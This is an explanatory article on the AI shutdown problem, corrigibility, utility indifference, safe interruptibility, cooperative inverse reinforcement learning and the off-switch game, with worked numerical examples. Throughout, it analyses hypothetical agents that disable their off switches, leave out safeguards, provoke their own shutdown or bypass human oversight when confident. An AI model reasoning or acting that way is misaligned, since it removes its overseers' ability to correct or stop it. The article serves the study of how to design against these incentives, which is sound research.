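# Why reward-seeking agents may ignore human instructions: the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

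## Why a reward-maximising agent has reason to ignore an instruction: ideas before 2016

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a person who can switch a machine off and a machine that can prevent it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to work out when a machine built to pursue an objective would leave its switch alone. They based it on their wider framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine has to infer from a person's behaviour what that person wants. Both models address an older worry that a machine competently pursuing a fixed objective can have a reason to disregard an order to stop, leaving people without the means to correct it or contest its decisions.

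### The coffee robot

In AI research, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do. The state is the condition of those surroundings at a given moment, for example that the robot is in the hall, the pot is full and the off switch works. An action is anything the robot can do in that state, and each action makes some next states more likely than others. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, which here is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. Several of the authors below use "utility function" for much the same thing. The robot's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to what will follow each action. The expected value of an action is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. A reward-maximising agent takes the action with the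 highest expected value.

None of this requires the agent to have a mind. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), a philosopher's paper on the subject, assumes only that the agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences.

Now suppose the robot estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way to the kitchen. It can disable the switch first, which would reduce its reward by 0.01, say because of the delay. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee and its expected reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it disables the switch. The reward function has no term for survival or the switch. Disabling the switch raises the expected reward by 0.09 only because it makes the robot more likely to deliver the coffee.

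By the same calculation, the robot gains from disabling the switch whenever doing so sacrifices less reward than the probability of shutdown multiplied by the reward that shutdown would forfeit. For one cup, that limit is 0.10. If the robot has a hundred cups to deliver and a shutdown at the start would forfeit all of them, it will give up as much as ten cups' worth of reward to keep the switch from working. Thornley proves more generally that the more weight an agent gives to later rewards, the more it will give up now to control a button that someone may press later. Designers could weaken this incentive by having the agent give later rewards little weight, but it would then not be much use for long tasks.

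None of this happens unless the robot's beliefs cover the switch and some available action can affect it. Thornley contrasts this with MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, which has no representation of people who could shut it down and no move that would stop them. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

### From Turing to Russell

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote this passage at the start of their paper on the off-switch game. In it, Turing does not explain why a machine might try to prevent people from switching it off.

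In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried mainly that people would be too slow to stop a machine, not that it would resist. Operators need a working control and need to know when to use it, and they cannot know in time if the machine handles data faster than they can follow. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time must make certain beforehand that the machine's built-in aim is "the purpose which we really desire" and not merely a likeness of it. He came closer to the idea of resistance in a passage on slavery, where he observed that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence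 and complete subservience do not go together.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro supplied the missing step in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection. His stock example is a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which gives it a reason to stay on because it can't play when it is off. A subgoal adopted because it serves another goal is called an instrumental goal. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list self-protection alongside self-improvement, preserving one's present goals and acquiring resources, and they note exceptions. An agent whose partners respond to its goals may do better by changing those goals, for instance so that it always honours contracts and others will deal with it.

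Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that listeners at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, to object to the argument. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the usual objection was that an AI would have no reason to resist unless a programmer had given it an incentive for self-preservation. The coffee calculation refutes this objection because it includes no such incentive. However, the calculation does assume an agent that plans towards a goal. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that very capable AI need not take that form and could instead consist of many specialised tools, none of which pursues a long-term goal. Others doubt that developers would stop at tools when agents are more useful.

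Russell gave the argument its best-known form. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which he wrote for Scientific American in June 2016, a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He argues that this incentive follows logically from having any purpose, and is neither innate nor built in by the robot's makers. Russell also summarised the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

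### Paying the agent to be indifferent

By then, researchers had tried to remove the incentive. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the desired property in *Corrigibility*. In their definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates and preferably assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

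Soares and colleagues dismissed the most natural fix, a penalty for tampering. A 0.2 penalty for disabling the switch will make the coffee robot with one cup to fetch leave it alone. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought to define as tampering, so the agent still gains by finding a way to stay on that falls outside the definition. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that searches for such a way dangerous even if it finds none.

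They then studied shutdown as the simplest case of correction. They asked for a single reward function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. It builds successors and helpers only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
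5. In all other respects it pursues its normal task.

The second and third conditions are in tension, as the coffee robot shows. Suppose the designer gives it a reward of k for shutting down after a press. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.9 + 0.1k. If k is below 0.9, the robot does better by disabling the switch for 0.99. If k is above roughly 1.01, and guaranteeing a press also reduces its reward by 0.01, the robot does better by getting itself switched off. Setting k too high may be the worse error, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could do deliberate harm so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that aim at shutdown and argues that this danger is less serious, partly because an agent with access to its own off-button would simply push it. The safe values of k lie in a narrow range between the two thresholds, and this range shrinks further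 as the robot loses less reward by interfering.

A fixed payment also goes out of date. If the robot comes upon a way to deliver three cups, normal operation is worth 3 and a payment of 1 is far too low. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, utility indifference, which recalculates the payment for every first action a. Write N for the normal reward and S for a reward that favours shutting down. After a press the agent receives S plus a correction

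f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is a bonus that makes up for everything the agent loses by stopping. The second is a penalty that cancels whatever it expected to gain from being stopped. Whether or not the press comes, the expected total is the same: E[N | no press, a].

Once someone has pressed the button, no later choice can change f(a), so the agent acts on S alone and shuts down. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues N and is certain that nobody will ever press the button, so it will not accept even a small loss merely to change the probability of a press.

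That certainty also makes the scheme fail. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the stop button would take slightly more effort. The agent skips that work. Leaving out the safeguard lowers S if the button is pressed, perhaps enormously, but the penalty term shrinks by the same amount, and the bonus grows by the effort saved. The agent gains even if people try to stop the machines and cannot. The scheme therefore fails the fourth condition entirely, because an agent that is indifferent to the button is also indifferent to whether the button keeps working.

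In the other failure, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news, the agent arranges for its shutdown button to be pressed when things go badly. This breaks the condition against causing its own shutdown. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. Now suppose it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but in a richer setting the agent could commit itself to something destructive whenever events disappoint, so that people step in and stop it.

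They thought a different treatment of conditional probabilities might fix the second problem. The first looked harder to them because the method works by compensating the agent for lost reward. They also left open what "shut down" should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once may endanger people nearby.

### Interruptions that do not distort learning

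Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that already knows how its world works. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, so interruptions can affect what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Outdoor work therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important and did not intend the interruptions to discourage it.

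Their remedy is for the button to temporarily replace the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another, such as "stop moving", while leaving the task unchanged. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy converges on what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and describes it as learning the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of interruptions.

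Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Forced actions do not enter that score, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, forced or not, so interruptions can lower its estimates. They show the effect in a two-state example where each later step counts half as much as the one before. The best course is worth 2 without interruptions, and a less rewarding course that is never interrupted is worth 1.8. When the better course is interrupted at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to choose the other one. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead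 of the forced one.

Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run and that masters every deterministic computable environment. They offered it as a counter-example to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. However, the theorems describe behaviour in the long run. The agent must keep exploring, so at first it has to ignore the button some of the time. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, the chance of ignoring a press is still about 7% after a million steps. The theorems also assume that the designer got the reward function right, as in the rain example, where the person is protecting the robot and does not disagree with its objective.

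The two remedies, indifference and ignorance, are closely related. Everitt and colleagues classify Orseau and Armstrong's algorithms under indifference, but they also describe Q-learning as a case of "ignorance" because it behaves as if it will always act optimally in future. They cite a proof by Armstrong that ignorance and indifference are in a certain sense equivalent. In both cases the agent acts as if no one will stop it, so it has no reason to resist the off switch or to preserve it.

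### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Soares and colleagues were not persuaded that an agent would accept correction if it were unsure whether its objective was right. For example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and left to find out what satisfies them, would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the questions its designers left open, and their mistake was telling it to maximise internal satisfaction in the first place.

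A plainer obstacle is that a robot unsure of its reward can act just like one that is certain of it. Suppose the coffee robot gives 80% probability to the coffee being welcome, worth 1, and 20% to its owner having given up caffeine, which makes a cup worth −1. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a power cut stops the robot one time in ten, leaving its power supply as it is gives an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Securing the supply reduces the reward by 0.01 and gives 0.59, so the robot secures it. A robot certain that coffee is worth exactly 0.6 would make the same choice.

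This holds for any plan and any set of candidate reward functions. A plan leads to the same states with the same probabilities whichever candidate is the true one, and expected totals are sums. Adding up the rewards under each candidate and then averaging the totals therefore gives the same result as averaging the candidates first and then adding up the rewards. Each plan gets the score it would get if the average were known to be the true reward function, so the best plan is also the same.

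Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this result well known and note that it assumes the agent can never learn anything more about its reward. A power cut gives the robot no information about whether anyone wants coffee, but the robot can learn a great deal when a person reaches for the switch because she does not want the coffee. An agent that treats her reaching as evidence can have reason to let her press the switch.

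## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016

### Inferring what a person wants from what she does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard method for an agent to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL does the reverse, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

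Many versions of IRL use Bayes' rule. Suppose the coffee robot is 80% sure its owner still drinks coffee, and one morning she walks straight past the pot. Suppose also that a coffee drinker does this one morning in ten, while someone who has given up caffeine always does it. The two explanations have weights of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so the probability that she wants coffee falls to 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. If a welcome cup is worth 1 and an unwelcome one −1, the expected value of making coffee drops from 0.6 to about −0.43, and the robot should stop.

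Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many usually fit the same actions. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour. IRL methods therefore need a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as a prior, which assigns each one a probability before any evidence is seen. Many methods also assume a noisily rational human, who errs more often when less is at stake, so that one odd choice does not rule a candidate out.

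One way to address the problem is to use IRL, so that the robot watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this plan.

One flaw in inverse reinforcement learning is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine and then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A useful robot would have the coffee ready while the person washes her face. This flaw is easy to repair by giving the robot a fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and having it learn what that reward consists of.

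The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person being watched does the task as if no robot were there. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching, or for the robot to learn by asking what a button does or making a bad first pot under supervision.

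The assumption can even leave a person with no way to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks. A human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already in place. The L-shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape can only be continued at the side. Suppose she wants the other shape, to which the robot gives probability b, and she puts her block at the side. The robot expects an efficient builder to do this every time if she wants the other shape and half the time if she wants the L. By Bayes' rule, its new probability for the other shape is

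b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still thinks the L more likely and completes it. It would also have completed the L if she had put her block on top. Whenever b starts below one third, she cannot prevent the wrong shape, however rational the robot takes her to be. She can't get her message across because of how the robot interprets her actions, not because it has a motive to resist her. If both of them expected actions to carry information, a builder who wanted the L would put her block on top, so a block at the side could only mean the other shape.

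### The game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore made the human a player. A CIRL game has two players, the human H and the robot R, and the following parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world. Both players see the current state.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to H and to R.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what H wants. It stays the same throughout the game, and only H observes it.
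- r is the reward function. It gives a number r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) to each state and pair of actions, and the number depends on θ.
- P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know P₀, so it also serves as R's prior.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.

In a kitchen example, θ is either tea or coffee, with equal probability. It turns out to be tea, which only H knows. Both H and R see the current state, in which the kettle is empty and the cups are clean. For their first actions, H gets out the teabags while R fills the kettle, which is useful for either drink. Both receive the same reward, which is 0 because there is nothing to drink yet. Each sees what the other did, and in the next state the kettle is full and the teabags are on the counter. In the next round, R can use what it learned from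 H's action and fetch the teapot.

R receives the reward but does not observe its amount. In the formal definition, R's policy can depend only on past states and actions, whereas H's can also depend on θ. If R could see its reward, it could often use it to work out θ and would have little need to watch H.

The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. H still has a reason to teach because R's later actions will also earn her reward, so it can be worth giving up a little reward now to have a better-informed partner. R has a reason to learn because its reward depends on θ, and it cannot choose well without some idea of what θ is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has his own goals. R has no separate goals, so all the misalignment in the game comes from what R does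 not know.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also contrasts CIRL with a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, in which a robot helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. That model treats the person as part of the robot's environment. The robot has to predict her behaviour, but nothing in the model gives her a reason to change it so that the robot understands her better.

### Reducing two players to one

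A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for H and one for R, and the best pair earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Finding the best pair means planning for players who each see different things, which is in general a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Each player may need to form beliefs about what the others have seen and what they believe. General algorithms for Dec-POMDPs take time that grows doubly exponentially.

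The problem is easier with one player, though still hard. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities, called its belief, after every observation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any CIRL game can be turned into a POMDP. The conversion works because H and R have the same information, except that only H knows θ. The POMDP's decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and gives H a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "reach for the teabags if you want tea and for the beans if you want coffee". H follows the rule using her actual preference. The coordinator sees her action and updates the probabilities that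 she wants tea or coffee.

The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies the players could follow, and the players can work out what the coordinator would order because they see everything it sees. The coordinator's best plan is therefore also the best pair of policies for H and R. Each hidden state in the coordinator's problem consists of a world state and a value of θ, so 1,000 world states and 10 possible values of θ give 10,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include everything each player has privately observed, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with time.

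R therefore needs to remember very little. In a POMDP, the best policy depends on the past only through the current belief. In a CIRL game, both players see the world state, so the belief is only about θ. There is always a best pair of policies in which R's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, while H's depend on those and on θ itself. If each player has four actions, ten rounds allow about 1.1 trillion sequences of moves. If tea and coffee are the only candidates for θ, R needs to keep only one number from any of those sequences, the probability of tea.

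The saving is limited because the coordinator has to choose among rules for H, and the number of rules is the number of H's actions raised to the power of the number of candidates for θ. If H and the robot have four actions each and there are two candidates, the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 options at every step. With ten candidates, it has about 4.2 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) set out to avoid this growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

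### Paperclips and staples

The paper's worked example is small enough to solve by hand. H and R make office supplies, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much H values paperclips relative to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. R begins with a uniform prior, treating every value of θ as equally likely.

The game has two steps. In the learning phase, only H acts, and she can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. In the deployment phase, only R acts, and it can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call games of this form apprenticeship games, because the robot first observes a demonstration and then works unsupervised.

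After H acts, R will learn nothing more about θ, so its best choice is to act as if θ equalled its average estimate, m. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90m, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), and fifty of each are worth 50 for any m. R should make ninety staples if m is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if m is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between.

Suppose H acts as if she were alone. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2 the options are equal, and in the paper she makes one of each. If R expects this behaviour and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/2. The average is 1/4, so R makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, R makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 1/2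 and makes 50 of each.

But if H knows that R will respond in this way, her small choice determines the whole output. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the options she really faces:

| H makes | R then makes | Total | Worth to H | Worth if θ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 47.84 |
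| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ | 44.16 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). H should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

At θ = 0.48, H slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.04, and R then makes 90 staples, worth 46.80, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each item instead, her turn is worth 1, which is 0.04 less. But R learns from this to make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.20 more than the 90 staples and brings the total to 51.

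R has no reason to change its behaviour in response. Now that H is teaching, if H makes two staples, θ is below 41/92. The average of that range is about 0.22, so R still makes staples. If H makes one of each, θ is between the two thresholds, where the average is one half, so R still makes 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

The thresholds show that the best way to teach a robot that runs IRL can be to break IRL's assumption that H acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this. In this example, an R that still makes the assumption will wrongly conclude from one of each that θ is exactly one half, but it will still make the right batch.

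The gain from teaching is large for some preferences but small on average. H's choice changes for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.27. Even if R knew θ from the start, the expected total would be only about 69.28, so a single well-chosen action gives R nearly all the useful information about θ.

### Teaching on a grid

To see whether teaching matters in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving about a grid with either 3 or 10 landmarks, whose positions both players knew. Each landmark raised or lowered the reward of the squares around it by a random amount between −1 and 1 that only H knew. H steered the robot for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the map, while R watched. R then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself, using what it had inferred.

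The researchers compared two ways for H to demonstrate, with R running the same IRL algorithm in both. The "expert" H collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration, while the "instructive" H gave up some reward to be more informative. The instructive H worked out how much time R would expect someone with her preferences to spend near each landmark, then chose a path that balanced collecting reward against matching those expectations.

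In one of the paper's illustrations, the grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so R learns little besides where the maximum is. The instructive path goes through both areas, so R's estimate of the rewards is much more accurate.

The full experiment used 500 random sets of rewards for each number of landmarks, and both versions of H demonstrated every set. The main measure was regret, the reward that R lost because it acted on its inference and not on the true reward function. The researchers also measured the distance between the inferred and the true reward parameters. The thesis gives the averages, and lower is better for both measures:

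| Landmarks | Demonstration | Regret | Distance from true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by 98% with 3 landmarks and by 73% with 10. All differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). With 10 landmarks, the robot's estimate of the parameters hardly improved but its behaviour improved a great deal, so it mostly learned what affected how it should act.

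A follow-up experiment varied how competent R expected H to be. Regret was lowest when R expected her to be good but imperfect. R learns nothing from watching H if it expects her to behave randomly. If it expects perfection, H cannot show which reward function is hers, because many reward functions have the same best path.

In these experiments, H was an algorithm, not a person. It knew how R made its inferences, and the researchers tuned how it balanced reward against information before the game began. The results therefore suggest how much a capable teacher could gain, but they don't show whether real users would teach this way without help.

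### What the model assumes

CIRL assumes a single human who knows θ from the start and never changes her mind. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that how reasonable this is depends on what θ represents. If θ is what would be good for her overall, it may well be stable, but she hardly knows it in full, and its connection with her behaviour could be extremely complicated. If θ is what she wants today, her behaviour is a better guide to it, but it changes. He also gave the example of a child, or a visitor from a place without tea or coffee, who has to try both before her choices show which she prefers. A robot that inferred her preference from her first cup could keep making the wrong drink. He described CIRL as the simplest base case of the wider class of assistance games, and said that the game people will play with advanced AI has many humans, changing rewards and far more hidden information.

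The model also assumes that R and H share a correct prior, P₀, the distribution from which θ is drawn. R can recover from a somewhat inaccurate prior as evidence comes in, but not from one that gives the true θ zero probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise it. A robot that considers only whether its owner wants tea or coffee will never conclude that she wants to be left alone, whatever she does. Hadfield-Menell regards missing features as a common cause of failure in existing systems. His example is Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

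Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worried most in 2016 about the assumption that H and R coordinate. The reduction to one player finds the best that H and R could do if they agreed on both policies before H learned θ. They wrote that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", although the solution might still help to train people to be better teachers. R needs the agreement because what it learns from an action depends on which policy it thinks H is following. If H makes two staples, R should infer an average θ of 1/4 if she acts as if alone, but 1/6 if she makes staples only when θ is below 1/3.

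A mismatch matters most when H's actions have no value except as signals. Filan pointed out that H could, in principle, type out her reward function and let R act on it. Hadfield-Menell replied that such codes can carry a lot of information but are very brittle. If R decodes them by the wrong rule, there is no limit to how badly it can do, and a small error could make it minimise H's reward. A demonstration carries less information, but it relies only on the safer assumption that people tend to do what they want.

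It is also not enough to require that each player respond as well as possible to the other. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that some CIRL games have several pairs of policies that meet this requirement, and that some of these pairs earn less than others. In his example, H can demonstrate a task by either of two equally good routes, and R will later have to decide whether to enter terrain that H may love or hate. If H picks a route at random and R ignores her choice, R has to guess about the terrain, but neither player gains by changing policy alone. If they agree that one route means "enter" and the other means "stay out", R always decides correctly. The opposite code would work equally well, but if the two players used different codes, R would decide wrongly every time.

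In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the players have to learn to coordinate. The game repeats many times, H's preference can change between rounds, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. They give learning algorithms for both players that, over a long run, earn on average at least about 63% (exactly, 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The assistant can use any of a broad family of algorithms, but H has to follow a particular one, so the result still assumes that someone can prescribe the human's behaviour.

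In a CIRL game, R treats an order from H as evidence about θ, like any of her other actions, and follows it only when doing so has the highest expected reward. In the office-supplies example, H cannot object once R's turn has come, because the rules ignore anything she does then. The 2016 paper on CIRL does not analyse an off switch, but Hadfield-Menell's slides in *The Off Switch* treat shutdown as a separate CIRL game, in which H can respond to R's proposed action by switching R off.

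## The off-switch game, 2016–2017

In the office-supplies example, H could not object once R's turn had come. In the off-switch game she can, unless R chooses to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the paper had two origins. He and his co-authors wanted to bring the ideas of Soares and colleagues about corrigibility into the framework of assistance games. Russell had also been giving talks about the risks of advanced AI, where the idea of simply turning a system off kept coming up. The group thought their point about incentives was fairly clear, but it was not getting across, so they put it into a very small model. They produced a first version in 2016 and published the paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. When Filan asked whether the paper had convinced the people they were arguing with, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really", mainly because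 those people had moved on to other concerns.

### Three moves

R is considering a single action, a. Its value to H is Uₐ, and a switched-off robot is worth 0, so a negative Uₐ means that H would rather have R off. H knows Uₐ, while R only has a belief about it. R moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which bypasses H. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can defer, which the paper writes as w(a). R tells H that it would like to do a, then waits. H either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
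- It can switch itself off.

As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same reward:

| R's move | H would let R go ahead | H would switch R off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| Defer | Uₐ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the robot chooses whether a person can turn it off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the aim was to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, which a model can measure only if it includes an option without oversight. Acting at once therefore stands for any way of getting around H, including keeping her away from the button.

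Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that H cannot write down her reward function correctly. She may have told R something about it before the game starts, and R's belief reflects the uncertainty that remains. They also argue that a robot with perfect knowledge of her reward function would still need an off switch, because H may know a fact about the world that R lacks, and R could then choose a course of action that she knows to be disastrous.

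To compare R's choices, write π(Uₐ) for the probability that H lets the action go ahead when it is worth Uₐ. If R defers, it receives Uₐ with that probability and otherwise 0, so it expects E[π(Uₐ)Uₐ]. If R does not defer, it takes the better of acting, worth E[Uₐ] on average, and switching itself off, worth 0. The deference incentive is the difference:

Δ = E[π(Uₐ)Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0}.

R defers if Δ is positive and decides by itself if Δ is negative. Subtracting the value of acting from the value of deferring leaves E[−Uₐ(1 − π(Uₐ))]. Subtracting the value of switching off, which is 0, leaves E[Uₐπ(Uₐ)]. Deferring has to beat both alternatives, so Δ is the smaller of the two margins:

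Δ = min{E[−Uₐ(1 − π(Uₐ))], E[Uₐπ(Uₐ)]}.

The factor 1 − π(Uₐ) is the probability that H stops the action, so deferring has a positive margin over acting when the actions she stops are harmful on average. It has a positive margin over switching off when the actions she approves are beneficial on average. R therefore defers when it would agree with H's answer, whichever it is, after hearing it. If R would still think an order mistaken after taking it into account as evidence, R has a reason to bypass her.

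### Deferring to a rational human

Suppose first that H never makes a mistake. She lets the action go ahead if Uₐ is zero or more and switches R off if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that R then never loses by deferring:

1. H stops only harmful actions. The margin over acting is therefore the probability that the action is harmful, multiplied by the average size of the harm. This is the harm avoided, and it cannot be negative.
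2. H approves every beneficial action. The margin over switching off is therefore the probability that the action is beneficial, multiplied by the average benefit. This is the benefit kept, and it cannot be negative either.
3. Δ is the smaller of the harm avoided and the benefit kept, so it is at least zero.
4. If R gives some probability to the action being beneficial and some to its being harmful, both amounts are above zero. Δ is then positive, and deferring is R's only best move.

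For example, suppose R believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If R defers to a rational H, she approves the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so R expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The harm avoided is 4, the benefit kept is 8, and Δ is 4.

R prefers to ask even though it thinks the action is probably good. This holds however confident R is, but the incentive to ask shrinks as its confidence grows. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so Δ falls to 0.2.

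The result depends on why R gets switched off. Suppose that, if R waits, a faulty fuse cuts its power one time in five, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once. A rational H also switches R off one time in five, but waiting for her is worth 8 because she switches R off only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors regard the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues as essentially the fuse version of the game. If the chance of shutdown does not depend on Uₐ, a robot can at best be indifferent to its off switch, which is also what the earlier method of utility indifference achieved.

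In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that R has an incentive to accept oversight when it is uncertain how to evaluate its action and also knows that the person's behaviour reveals something about the answer. The fuse removes the second condition.

Certainty removes the first. Suppose R is sure that the action is worth exactly u. If u is positive, R's alternative to deferring is to act, so

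Δ = uπ(u) − u = −u(1 − π(u)).

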